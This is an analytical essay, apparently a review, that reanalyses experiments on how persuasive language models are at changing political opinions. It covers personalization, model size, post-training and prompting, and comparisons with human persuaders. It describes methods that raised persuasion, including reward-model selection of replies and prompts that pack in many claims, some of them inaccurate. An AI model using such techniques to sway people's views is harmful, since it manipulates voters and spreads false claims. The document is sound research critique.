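The corrected article still says that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. This claim compares the effect of personal information for GPT-4 (+48.7%) with its effect for humans (−15.7%). Dividing 1.487 by 0.843 gives a ratio of 1.76. If the two effects are treated as independent, the published intervals imply a range of about 1.0 to 3.1 for that ratio and a p-value of about .05, which is borderline evidence. The human debaters also had only a few minutes to read the personal information and work out how to use it.

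It was also unclear how GPT-4 could have benefited from the personal data. Its personalized and ordinary arguments had nearly the same style by every measure Salvi and colleagues used. They suggested that the data might have changed which issues GPT-4 raised rather than how it wrote. This is possible, but the correction means the data may not have helped at all.

The debate format makes the result harder to compare with other experiments. People who argue for a position can talk themselves into it, and in every group except the one facing personalized GPT-4, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to defend. Every group debated, so the experiment shows which opponents did better but not how much any of them changed opinions compared with no debate.

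### Two experiments that found no clear benefit

Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration and one on how schools should handle controversial topics. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view. In each experiment, about 310 people read a generic message, and about as many read a message tailored to a long list of facts about them, including age, religion, income, occupation and party. Two other groups had six-turn conversations with GPT-4. In one group it argued directly, and in the other it used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change.

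Every treatment except motivational interviewing on immigration shifted opinions, typically by 2.5 to 4 points compared with the control group. The researchers had predicted that generic messages would do worst, tailored messages better and conversations best, but they found no such order.

The article doesn't report 95% intervals for the differences between treatments, but we can estimate them roughly from its statements about power. Argyle and colleagues wrote that they could detect differences of 2 points, and perhaps 1.5. If they meant with the usual 80% power, dividing those differences by 2.8 gives a standard error of 0.5 to 0.7 points. The 95% interval for the difference between tailored and generic messages would then extend about 1.0 to 1.4 points on either side of the estimate.

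Even if the tailored and generic messages had tied exactly, each experiment would still have been consistent with a gain of about 1 point from tailoring. Argyle and colleagues call any remaining gain "very small". But if a generic message has an effect of 2.5 to 4 points, 1 extra point is an improvement of 25% to 40%, which a campaign would welcome.

The tailoring may also have been superficial. Argyle and colleagues had another model summarize the main argument of each message, and the summaries for tailored and generic messages largely overlapped. They meant to change the presentation while keeping the argument constant. But if personal data help mainly by showing which argument to use, as Salvi and colleagues suspected, these experiments were unlikely to find much of an effect.

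### A small gain in a very large sample

The 2025 chat experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British participants, enough to measure a gain that the other studies would almost certainly have missed. Chats without personalization moved opinions by 8.5 points, and personalization added 0.43 points, an improvement of about 5%.

The team personalized the chats in three ways. The simplest was to include the participant's starting opinion, and their explanation of it, in the model's instructions. The second was to train models on earlier conversations paired with this information and nine demographic and political facts. In the third, a separate model used the same information to choose the most promising of at least a dozen replies at each turn. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment, although the estimates for individual methods are less certain than the average.

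The interval of 0.22 to 0.64 points excludes an improvement of 10% over the ordinary chats, which would be 0.85 points. If an improvement of 5% is enough to matter, the result is inconclusive. By contrast, the debate experiment can't distinguish no gain from a very large one.

The gain may be small partly because every conversation is somewhat personalized. A model that starts with no information about a person can learn their reasons from their first reply and respond to them. The 0.43 points are therefore the value of having the information at the start. Personal data might add more to a single message, where the model has no reply to learn from.

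These experiments seem to contradict Argyle and colleagues about the value of conversation itself. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatting with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points more than reading one of its messages, a 41% improvement, and they describe this as a sharp contrast with smaller studies. But a 41% improvement on the effects that Argyle and colleagues found would be only 1.0 to 1.6 points, which their experiments could easily have missed.

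### Do the studies conflict?

The table shows the main comparisons on a 0 to 100 scale, with ratings converted the same way as the earlier campaign-ad ratings. Only the last three rows are about opinions on an issue.

| Study | Data used | Compared with | Outcome | People | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, Rome | Personality | Generic ad | Rating of ad | 297 | 7.2 | 1.9 to 12.3 |
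| Matz and colleagues, sneakers | Personality | Generic ad | Rating of ad | 297 | 2.8 | −2.6 to 8.3 |
| Simchon and colleagues, ChatGPT | Openness | Ad one SD further from a match | Rating of ad | About 800 | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Carrella and colleagues, first study | Openness | Non-matching ad | Rating of ad | 666 | 5.4 | 1.5 to 9.2 |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | GPT-4 without data | Opinion | 300 | About 6 | −0.4 to 12.5 |
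| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics and politics | Generic message | Opinion | About 630 per issue | Not significant | Estimate ± 1.0 to 1.4 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion, reasons and demographics | Ordinary chat | Opinion | 76,977 in all | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |

The figure for the debates is approximate. Salvi and colleagues report that personalized GPT-4 beat human debaters by 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or 9 points out of 100. Multiplying the 9 points by the ratio of the logarithms of the two odds ratios, 0.397/0.594, gives an effect of about 6 points for the personal data.

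The studies' results on opinions conflict much less than their headlines suggest. A true gain of 0.43 points lies inside both the interval from the debates and the interval calculated from the 2024 microtargeting experiment's published p-value (−3.6 to 0.9). A test of whether those two studies and the British experiments could share one true gain gives p = .07, but p falls to about .003 with the smaller standard error that the 2024 experiment probably should have had. The gain probably varies between settings and may be negative in some.

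The type of data doesn't explain the pattern well. The debates used only basic demographic facts and produced the largest estimate for opinions, while the British models had people's own explanations of their views and gained little. Personality data look better in the table, but every study that used them measured ratings, so we can't tell whether personality is more useful than demographics or ratings are easier to raise than opinions.

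A gain of 0.43 points would rarely matter in an election. Under the earlier assumptions for converting opinions into votes, it would switch roughly 11 to 245 votes per million.

A better test of psychological tailoring would give a model people's personality scores, compare its messages with strong generic ones and measure opinions on the issue. If the standard deviation is 25 points, as used earlier, and adjusting for people's starting opinions cuts it to 15, the test would need about 3,500 people per group to detect a 1-point gain and about 19,000 to detect a gain of 0.43 points. The largest group in the studies of AI-written personality ads had about 800 people.

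## Does persuasive power stop growing as models get larger?

Neither of the two main experiments on model size found that persuasive power stops growing. In the 2024 message experiment, a tenfold increase in parameters made messages about 3 points more persuasive. The claim that this growth will soon end is based on exploratory analyses of the same data, which provide much weaker evidence. Larger models were also more persuasive in the British chat experiments of 2025, but two versions of GPT-4o, apparently of the same size, differed in persuasiveness by more than the gain expected from a tenfold increase in size.

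### Twenty-four models and a straight line

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version of the 2024 experiment. The researchers compared 22 open models, which anyone can download, with two commercial models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The open models ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters and came from five families, including Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5.

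A model fresh from its initial training is bad at following instructions, so the team trained all 22 open models further, a step called post-training. They used the same 10,000 examples for each model so that differences in post-training wouldn't be mistaken for effects of size. Each of the 24 models then wrote three messages on each of ten issues, such as border restrictions and abolishing the electoral college.

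About 19,500 of the 25,982 participants read one of these messages. The four largest models had about 2,400 readers each, and the 14 smallest had about 350 each.

The main analysis fits a line to the effects of all 720 messages:

effect = 5.77 + (1.26 + d) × (ln N − c) + issue + model + message

N is the number of parameters, ln is the natural logarithm, and c is the average of ln N across the models. The last three terms are deviations for the particular issue, model and message, and d allows the slope to differ between issues. The intercept is 5.77 points (95% interval 4.07 to 7.48), and the slope is 1.26 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.87).

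Because the slope is per unit of the natural log of parameter count, multiplying it by ln 2 gives the gain from doubling the parameters, and multiplying it by ln 10 gives the gain from a tenfold increase.

| Change in size | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the parameters | 0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Ten times the parameters | 2.9 | 1.5 to 4.3 |
| From 7 billion to 300 billion | 4.7 | 2.4 to 7.0 |

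This effect is clearly positive and not small. A gain of 2.9 points is half the 5.77-point average and about seven times what personalization added in the British chats.

The diminishing returns mentioned earlier are per parameter. Going from 70 to 700 billion parameters adds ten times as many parameters as going from 7 to 70 billion, for the same gain of 2.9 points. But if each generation of models is larger than the last by the same multiple, each generation brings the same gain, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale sets no upper limit on the total.

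Hackenburg and colleagues write that the intercept, 5.77 points, is the effect of a model with 37.9 billion parameters, the ordinary average of the 24 sizes. But if they centred the logarithms of the sizes, as they describe in their methods, it is the effect of a model with about 6.2 billion. The line would then have the same slope but reach 10.7 points at 300 billion parameters, instead of 8.4.

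### Issues and messages vary too

The slope's standard deviation between issues is 0.87, which is large compared with its average of 1.26. Combining it with the slope's standard error of 0.31 gives a rough 95% prediction interval for a new issue of −1.3 to 7.1 points per tenfold increase in model size. Larger models might therefore gain nothing on some issues and far more than average on others. This range is itself uncertain because it is based on only ten issues.

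In the preprint *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) found that messages about affirmative action had little effect and model size helped little, while both effects were larger for veterans' healthcare. They suggested that size might increase the messages' effect by a similar percentage on every issue, which would add more points where people are easier to persuade.

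Messages also varied in persuasiveness, with a standard deviation of 3.42 points after accounting for issue and model. If a campaign had one model write three messages and could tell which was best, that message would on average be 0.85 standard deviations, or 2.9 points, above the model's mean. Using a model ten times larger would add the same amount. Some of this variation probably comes from small models' incoherent messages, so choosing among a good model's messages may help less.

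### Did a 7-billion-parameter model match the frontier?

Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than the small model Qwen1.5-7B. Yet the fitted line implies a 4.7-point advantage over Qwen1.5-7B for a model with 300 billion parameters, the size the researchers assumed for the two commercial models.

The comparison between individual models is much less precise than the line. With 350 readers for Qwen and 2,400 for Claude, and a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points. Even if the two models had tied, the 95% interval would have extended 2.8 points on either side of zero, which is nearly the whole gain expected from a tenfold increase in size. Variation between messages widens the interval further.

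The experiment included several other models of about Qwen's size, so picking Qwen as the example after seeing the results also favours a model that did well partly by luck.

The British chat experiments tested Qwen1.5-7B again, with different post-training. It moved opinions by 5.4 points, and GPT-4o moved them by 8.4. This time the small model clearly trailed, by 3.0 points, with an interval of about 1.9 to 4.1 if the two published estimates are treated as independent. However, the earlier experiment used messages rather than chats and did not include GPT-4o.

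### The argument for a ceiling

The case for a ceiling starts with the fact that very small models often fail to persuade because they write nonsense, wander off topic or argue for the wrong side. Larger models make these mistakes less often. Once a model never makes them, making it larger can't make it more persuasive in this way.

To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each message a "task completion" score from 0 to 3, with one point each for being legible, being on topic and arguing for the assigned position. Two of the researchers scored 200 messages by hand, and GPT-4, which agreed with them 96% of the time, scored the full set.

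Models with an average task completion score of 2 or less were not persuasive, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. None of the other features tested, including message length, readability, and emotional or moral language, significantly predicted how persuasive a model was. Larger models had higher task completion scores, and both commercial models had the maximum score. When the researchers adjusted for this score, the association between model size and persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was no longer significant.

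Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, reported that the relationship between size and persuasiveness "disappeared" after this adjustment. Checking this requires the interval for the adjusted slope, which the journal article plots but doesn't state in the text. As a rough calculation, if the adjusted slope were exactly zero and its standard error were still 0.31, the upper end of its interval would be 0.61, or 1.4 points per tenfold increase in size. That is more than the average effect of a 2016 campaign ad on candidate ratings. Adjusting for something so closely tied to size would usually make the interval even wider.

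Adjusting for task completion also removes part of the effect of size, because larger models are better at completing the task. Similarly, taller basketball players score more partly because they can reach higher. Adjusting for reach could make height look irrelevant, even though taller players still score more.

For forecasting, though, the adjustment is sensible in principle. Future models can't improve on a perfect score, so the useful question is whether size helps among models that already have one. But this works only if the score captures every way in which size helps, and the score is very crude. A school essay could be legible, on topic and on the right side, and still be a poor argument. Models may reach a perfect score long before they exhaust the ways to be more persuasive.

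Nobody randomly assigned task completion, either. A model that stays on topic more often may also choose better evidence, and the adjustment would attribute the benefit of both to task completion. Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the analysis, and they similarly write that the inference about task completion should be "held lightly".

### Which curve fits best?

The other argument for a ceiling is based on the shape of the curve. Hackenburg and colleagues first added squared and cubed terms to the straight-line model. Neither significantly improved the fit, but that doesn't show that the trend is straight. For the journal version, they also compared five kinds of curve, again without preregistering the comparison.

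AIC and BIC in the table measure fit and penalize extra complexity, BIC more heavily. Their values show how far each curve is behind the best one. To get the prediction error, the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its readers' average agreement from the other models.

| Curve | Ceiling? | AIC | BIC | Prediction error | Gain from 300 billion to 30 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
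| Log-logistic | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1.40 | 1.25 points |
| Logistic | Yes | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.39 | Not given |
| Log-linear (the straight line) | No | 9.4 | 1.5 | 1.47 | 5.8 points |
| Power law | No | 11.3 | 3.5 | 1.51 | Up to about 5 points |
| Saturating growth | Yes | 95.4 | 87.6 | 3.17 | Not given |

The gain of 5.8 points comes from the slope in the main analysis, and the researchers calculated the other two.

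The log-logistic curve, which levels off, does clearly better than the straight line by AIC, but the two are almost equal by BIC, and their prediction errors differ by only 0.07 points. Yet they give very different forecasts for a model a hundred times larger. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between 1 and 5 points could matter a great deal in an election.

The data are sparse at the model sizes where the curves diverge. Only GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had more than 72 billion parameters, and their developers had not published their sizes. The researchers assumed 300 billion for both, as a cautious lower bound. When they assumed 1.7 trillion, the figure in unconfirmed reports, the evidence for levelling off became stronger, because the same persuasiveness at a greater size makes the curve flatter. If the models had fewer than 300 billion parameters, the evidence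 would be weaker.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also trained these two models in their own ways, while the other 22 all received the same post-training. If the companies' training made their models less persuasive, size would seem to matter less for persuasion than it does. Hackenburg and colleagues considered this unlikely, partly because both models complied with requests to write political messages. But the British experiments later showed that a developer's post-training can change persuasiveness by several points, even when the model complies with every request.

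### From the preprint to the journal

Hackenburg and colleagues made stronger claims in their June 2024 preprint than in the journal version of March 2025, although the main estimates were the same. In the preprint, they wrote that for static messages there "is an imminent ceiling" on the returns to size, and that task completion "appears to account for" the advantage of larger models. In the journal version, they wrote that models "may soon reach an effective ceiling" and that task completion "may mediate" the advantage.

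The preprint's title was also hard to reconcile with its conclusion. Under a logarithmic scaling law, persuasiveness rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in model size, so it can't be about to reach a ceiling. The journal version dropped the law from the title and added the curves that level off, which made the argument more consistent.

Hackenburg and colleagues limited their conclusion to single messages from models that were not trained to persuade and had no information about the reader. They estimated a ceiling of about 12 points under those conditions and noted that training a model for persuasion might raise it. They also suggested that larger models might have abilities that don't show in a 200-word message, and recommended testing longer conversations.

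### Size in the British chat experiments

Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran those tests in three experiments with 19 models and 707 political issues. The total of 76,977 given earlier counts responses. Going by Prolific account numbers, these came from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) also counts responses as people, reporting "nearly 77,000 UK participants". Repeat participation does not undermine the comparisons, because the researchers randomized people again in each experiment.

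This time, the researchers measured size by the computation used in a model's initial training, which is roughly 6 × parameters × the number of words or word fragments in the training text. They again gave a set of open models identical post-training, using 100,000 example conversations. The other models had their developers' own post-training, which differs between companies and is mostly secret.

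| Models | Gain per tenfold increase in computation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Open models with identical post-training | 1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with developers' own post-training | 0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |
| All models | 1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |

The first row is the cleanest test of size, and it shows a clear gain. Across the open models in the first experiment, the effect rose from 1.2 points for the smallest, with half a billion parameters, to 8.7 points for Llama 3.1, with 405 billion. Dropout can't explain the overall slope, which changed only from 1.59 to 1.58 when the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their original opinion.

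The second row is inconclusive because its interval includes both zero and a gain as large as the one in the first row. A separate test found that the slope was 1.39 points flatter for developers' models (interval 0.11 to 2.72), so size seems to predict persuasiveness less well among them. This doesn't show that size has stopped helping, because a benefit could be hidden if the developers of some larger models used post-training that made them less persuasive.

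The gain for the open models may be levelling off. The researchers preferred the straight line to a flexible curve because the curve did not predict significantly better. Among the open models, however, the curve predicted better by 2.5 units on their measure, with a standard error of 1.3, which is close to the usual threshold for significance.

Comparing the two largest open models doesn't settle whether persuasive power stops growing with size. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was 0.75 points more persuasive than the 70-billion-parameter version, with an interval of about −0.6 to 2.1 if the estimates are treated as independent. That range includes both no gain and growth that hasn't slowed.

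The slopes that Hackenburg and colleagues report don't support their suggestion that conversations might benefit more from model size than single messages do. Ten times the parameters made messages 2.9 points more persuasive in 2024, whereas ten times the computation made chats with the open models 1.8 points more persuasive. The units differ, but within a family of models trained on similar amounts of text, ten times the parameters means roughly ten times the computation, so the two slopes can be compared.

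### Four frontier models

The third experiment, which compared four commercial models, shows the effect of developers' post-training most clearly. The figures for computation are estimates by outside parties.

| Model | Training computation, relative to GPT-4o | Effect in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 1 | 8.6 | 7.8 to 9.4 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | About 1 | 11.8 | 11.0 to 12.6 |
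| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 9.7 to 11.4 |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 9.0 | 7.9 to 10.2 |

The March version of GPT-4o beat Grok-3 by 2.7 points and GPT-4.5 by 1.3, although the slope for the open models would put Grok-3 about 2 points above either version of GPT-4o if only size mattered.

In a direct comparison across all experimental conditions, the March version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August version. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training because they believe the two versions are otherwise the same. That is plausible, but only OpenAI knows everything it changed.

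They also point out that 3.5 points is more than the 3.2 points their line predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. But the slope's interval puts that prediction between 2.1 and 4.3 points, so the true figure could be above or below 3.5. The 3.5 points much more clearly exceeds the prediction for a tenfold increase, which has an upper limit of only 2.1 points.

### Training and prompting a model to persuade

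The researchers also tried to train models to be more persuasive. In the simpler method, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 points (p = .23), which corresponds to an interval of about −0.2 to 0.7. The null result is informative because the interval excludes a gain of 1 point or more.

The other method, described earlier for personalization, uses a second model, called a reward model, to pick the most promising of at least a dozen draft replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points, or about a third, to the open models' average effect of 7.3 points. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Hackenburg and colleagues report a rise from about 6 points to 9, roughly in line with the maximum gain of 51% in their abstract. That made the small model at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o.

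The researchers conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. But the reward model that chose the replies in their system was a version of GPT-4o, so the system as a whole was not small. The result shows that a small model can draft persuasive replies, but it doesn't show that one could also recognize them.

Reward modelling helped the commercial models much less, by 0.6 points on average. The estimate for them was −0.08 (p = .86) in the second experiment and 0.80 (p < .001) in the third. The interval in the second experiment extends roughly 1 point either side of zero, so it doesn't rule out the effect found in the third.

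The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers randomly assigned each chat one of eight prompts, including ones that asked the model to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. The most effective prompt told it to provide facts and evidence. The average effect with that prompt was 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points with a basic prompt that told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. The prompts for moral appeals and for listening first did worse than the basic one.

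Across prompts, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The claims did not have to be true. With the facts prompt, only 62% of claims from the March version of GPT-4o were rated accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts.

This is a problem for the ceiling argument, because any recent commercial model can write legibly, stay on topic and argue for the right side, yet such models differed in persuasive effect by more than 3 points in these chats. The task completion score could not detect differences in how many claims a model makes or how well it chooses them. When the researchers selected the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, the average effect was 15.9 points. That is above the 12-point ceiling estimated for single messages, though that estimate came from a different country and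 format.

### Is post-training more important than size?

In *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, a summary for the journal's publisher, Beckwith calls post-training and prompting the "dominant levers", ahead of model size and personalization. Whether that is right depends on how much someone changes each factor.

The gains of 51% and 27% are the largest from any method of each kind, while the gain from size is the average for a tenfold increase. Across the range of open models, size made a difference of 7.5 points, more than any prompt or training method did. A model with half a billion parameters had almost no persuasive effect.

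The comparison makes more sense for someone who already has a frontier model. Writing a better prompt costs almost nothing and adds about 2 points. Training a model with ten times the computation would be very expensive and, according to the line for all models, would add only about 1.6. Prompting is therefore the better choice, even though size contributed more to the persuasive power the model already has.

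### Larger models and newer models

The 2024 experiment was designed to test whether greater size makes a model more persuasive. It deliberately removed one of the main differences between new and old models by giving its open models the same post-training. A finding that greater size adds little therefore does not show that newer models add little, because developers also change other things between releases, including training data, post-training and the instructions a model receives. People worried about the next release need to know the effect of all these changes together.

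Newer models are not always more persuasive either. In the second British experiment, GPT-3.5 and the August version of GPT-4o both moved opinions by 8.45 points, although GPT-4o was newer and had used an estimated 15 times as much computation. The interval for the difference extends about 1.7 points on each side of zero, so one model could still be modestly more persuasive than the other. GPT-4.5 moved opinions 3 points more than both.

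Progress in persuasion is uneven, and model size is a poor guide to when the next jump will come. By 2026, frontier models were more persuasive than professional human persuaders in text chats, which the 2024 preprint gave little reason to expect. A company that retested its models for persuasion only after a large increase in training computation would have skipped the March 2025 update to GPT-4o, which apparently added 3.5 points without any increase in computation.

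## Are language models only as persuasive as people?

In text chats, frontier models are now more persuasive than people, including people who persuade for a living. Earlier reports that models and people were equally persuasive were mostly accurate for models released before mid-2025. But they described an average over very different settings, and the human comparison ranged from paid amateurs to campaign advertisements.

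### Early models against paid amateurs

Bai and colleagues compared AI and human messages twice. In the smoking-ban experiment described earlier, GPT-3's messages did 0.26 points better than those by fellow participants, with a 95% interval of −1.60 to 2.12. In a second experiment, with about 2,000 people, AI messages raised support for a ban on assault weapons by 1.81 points and human messages raised it by 2.35. The difference was −0.52 points (−1.74 to 0.70).

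The smoking-ban result alone is weak evidence of parity. The human messages raised support by 3.36 points, so an AI advantage of 2.12 points would have made GPT-3 63% more persuasive. Weighting the two experiments by their precision gives an average difference of −0.3 points (interval −1.3 to 0.7) and an average effect of 2.7 points for the human messages. Together, the experiments exclude an AI advantage of more than about 27%, which is reasonably good evidence of near-parity for these models on these two issues.

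The researchers also report Bayes factors, which show that the data were about 25 and 23 times more likely under a difference of exactly zero than under the alternative they chose. Bayes factors favor zero more strongly when the alternative gives a lot of weight to large differences, so they are less informative than the intervals about an advantage of 1 point.

Readers' suspicion of AI can't have made GPT-3's messages less persuasive. In the assault-weapons experiment, about 6% of people who read an AI message thought an AI program had written it, compared with about 5% of people who read a human message.

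Nobody had picked the best messages for either side of this comparison. When a person picked the best of five AI messages, the estimated effect was 0.94 points higher across the two experiments (−0.01 to 1.88, p = .052), a result consistent with no gain or with an improvement of about 80%. A real campaign would pick its messages, so we can't infer much from parity between unselected texts about how a campaign using AI would do against one without it.

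### An average of twelve comparisons

Hölbling and colleagues read 49 papers in full for their meta-analysis and kept seven. They dropped 38 for design reasons, such as the lack of a valid human comparison, and four more because key numbers were missing and the original researchers did not supply enough of them. The journal published the article in December 2025, but the search ended that May, so the newest model in the analysis is Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

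Across the 12 comparisons, the average difference (g) was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour (p = .530), with an interval of −0.048 to 0.093. On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, as in the invented trial, that difference would be about half a point, with an interval of −1.2 to 2.3.

This average doesn't depend much on which studies go into it. An earlier version, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, covered eight studies with 20,184 participants and found g = 0.01. In the appendix to the preprint by Hölbling and colleagues, the result for the nine peer-reviewed comparisons alone is 0.046, with a wider interval of −0.052 to 0.145. The upper end of that interval is 3.6 points on the same invented scale.

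But the individual comparisons differed far more than chance would explain. The meta-analysis reports I² = 76%, which means that about three-quarters of the variation between the estimates reflects real differences between settings. The article gives a confidence interval for the average, but readers who want to know about the next setting need a prediction interval. A rough one takes three steps:

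1. With two equal groups totalling N people, the sampling variance of g is about 4/N. Combining the 12 sample sizes in the standard way gives a typical sampling variance of 0.0031.
2. I² is τ² / (τ² + 0.0031). Setting this to 0.76 gives τ² = 0.0098, so τ is about 0.10.
3. The average has a standard error of 0.036, and the multiplier for 12 estimates is 2.2. The prediction interval is 0.02 ± 2.2 × √(0.0098 + 0.036²), or −0.21 to 0.25.

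As a check, weighting the 12 comparisons with this value of τ reproduces the published standard error.

The prediction interval is more than three times as wide as the confidence interval. On the invented scale, it runs from about −5 to 6 points. If a human message moved opinion by 6 points, an AI message in a new setting might move it by anywhere from 1 to 12 points. In about one setting in three, AI and human persuaders would differ by more than 2.5 points in either direction. So the average shows that AI's wins and losses roughly cancelled out across these studies, not that AI and people were equally persuasive in any one of them.

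Publication bias is another concern. Egger's test, which checks whether small studies tend to give different results from large ones, was significant (p = .018), as can happen when small studies with dull results go unpublished. The researchers judged the risk of bias to be low because a second method, trim-and-fill, estimated that no studies were missing. But this is itself a null result, and it is weak evidence because it is based on only 12 very different estimates.

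The researchers suggest that the lopsidedness comes from one small comparison, the GPT-4 debate experiment, which found a large AI advantage. They attribute that advantage to personalization, but the experiment's corrected result no longer supports this explanation.

### Can twelve estimates explain why results differ?

Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the results depended on the model, the subject, or whether people chatted with the AI or read a single message. None of these factors was significant on its own. For example, the AI's persuasiveness relative to people was 0.05 standard deviations lower with single messages than with chats, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.20 to 0.10. That is compatible with single messages being 5 points worse than chats on the invented scale or 2.5 points better.

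When the researchers put all three factors into one model, every coefficient became significant, and the model explained 82% of the real variation between comparisons. The estimated disadvantage of single messages grew from 0.05 to 0.49 standard deviations. On the invented scale, 0.49 standard deviations is 12 points, twice the effect of a typical AI message.

The table shows why this happened. Its last column gives the AI advantage that the combined model predicts for each kind of study, calculated from the published coefficients.

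| Model | Format | Subject | Comparisons | People | Predicted AI advantage (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Chat | Quiz | 1 | 708 | −0.07 |
| Claude | Chat | Politics | 2 | 8,411 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4 | Chat | Politics | 2 | 600 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | Message | Health | 2 | 734 | −0.05 |
| GPT-3 | Message | Propaganda | 1 | 4,116 | −0.10 |
| GPT-3 | Message | Health | 2 | 1,245 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3 or 3.5 | Message | Politics | 2 | 1,608 | −0.05 |

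Each row is a single study, and no two share the same combination of factors. The combined model uses six coefficients, including the intercept, to describe seven combinations, so it could closely fit almost any set of seven results. GPT-4 is the only model that appears in both formats, but its chats were about politics and its messages were about health. The supposed benefit of chatting therefore depends heavily on comparing a debate experiment with a study of health stories.

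The model's predictions for untested combinations look even less plausible. For a GPT-4 chat about health, it predicts an AI advantage of 0.44 standard deviations, or 11 points. It also predicts that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4 when the other factors are held constant. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the model may overfit, but they still suggest in their abstract that the three factors are "important contextual factors". They may well be, but this analysis does little to show which of them matter or by how much.

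### A null result from 87 games

Small studies comparing AI with people are still appearing, and their results can look like parity even when the AI is well ahead. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared people with o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, to test whether o3 could plan around what another person knows and wants.

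In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to pick one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows how each proposal affects three outcomes, such as safety and the speed of development, while the target knows only some of this. The persuader has to reveal the right facts and withhold others. In the "revealed" condition, the persuader also sees what the target knows and values. In the "hidden" condition, the persuader has to ask or guess.

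The target was a simple program in the first experiment, a person playing an assigned role in the second, and a person with their own views in the third. The table gives the percentage of games each persuader won, not points on an agreement scale. The intervals are based on the published percentages and are probably slightly too narrow, because people played several games each.

| Target | Condition | o3 | People | Difference | 95% interval |
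|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% of 200 | 29% of 202 | −23 | −30 to −16 |
| Program | Revealed | 65% of 200 | 22% of 199 | +43 | 34 to 52 |
| Person in a role | Hidden | 51% of 43 | 34% of 44 | +17 | −3 to 37 |
| Person in a role | Revealed | 66% of 35 | 35% of 62 | +31 | 11 to 51 |
| Person with own views | Hidden | 43% of 23 | 37% of 57 | +6 | −18 to 30 |
| Person with own views | Revealed | 94% of 18 | 54% of 48 | +40 | 22 to 58 |

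In the hidden role-play games, o3's estimated lead over human persuaders was 17 percentage points. The difference was not significant (p = .103), but the confidence interval includes a lead of more than twice that size. With about 44 games on each side, the minimum detectable effect was 29 points. Even if o3 and the human persuaders had won equally often, the interval would have extended 20 points in each direction. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 380 games on each side.

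The team planned 200 games per condition but cut this to 100 because so many participants dropped out. They then excluded 182 of the 413 role-play games because the target's opening choice did not fit the target's assigned values. These decisions were sensible, but they left a sample too small to detect any but very large differences.

o3's lead over people was significant in the revealed games but not in the hidden ones. This doesn't show that o3 needed information about the target's mind to do better than people. The two leads differ by 14 points, and the researchers' test of whether o3 and people gained differently from the revealed information gave p = .398. Across both conditions, o3 won 58% of the role-play games and people won 35%, a lead of 23 points with an interval of roughly 9 to 37. The apparent parity in the hidden games therefore came from splitting a small sample in two.

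The games against the program had about 200 on each side, and people clearly outperformed o3 in the hidden condition. The program changed its choice only if the persuader worked out which facts it lacked, and it revealed nothing unprompted. Moore and colleagues found that o3 asked fewer questions than people did and gave away more facts, which failed against the program but worked on human targets. Whether people or models are more persuasive can therefore also depend on the target.

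### Chatbots against campaign videos

Nearly half of the participants in the meta-analysis come from two comparisons in the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues. In both, the human side was a video rather than a live persuader.

Their first experiment had 5,198 participants. Some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, the lower fee for a state's residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supported the policy because he had known excellent students who could not afford college. The researchers chose this video because it had worked very well in an earlier study.

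The chatbot raised support for immigrants' benefits by 9.1 points on a 0 to 100 scale and the video raised it by 8.7, both relative to an unrelated control video. The published p-value of .601 implies a confidence interval of about −1.0 to 1.7 points for the difference. That excludes a chatbot advantage of more than about 20%, which makes this better evidence of parity than most. Five weeks later, the two effects were still statistically indistinguishable (p = .758).

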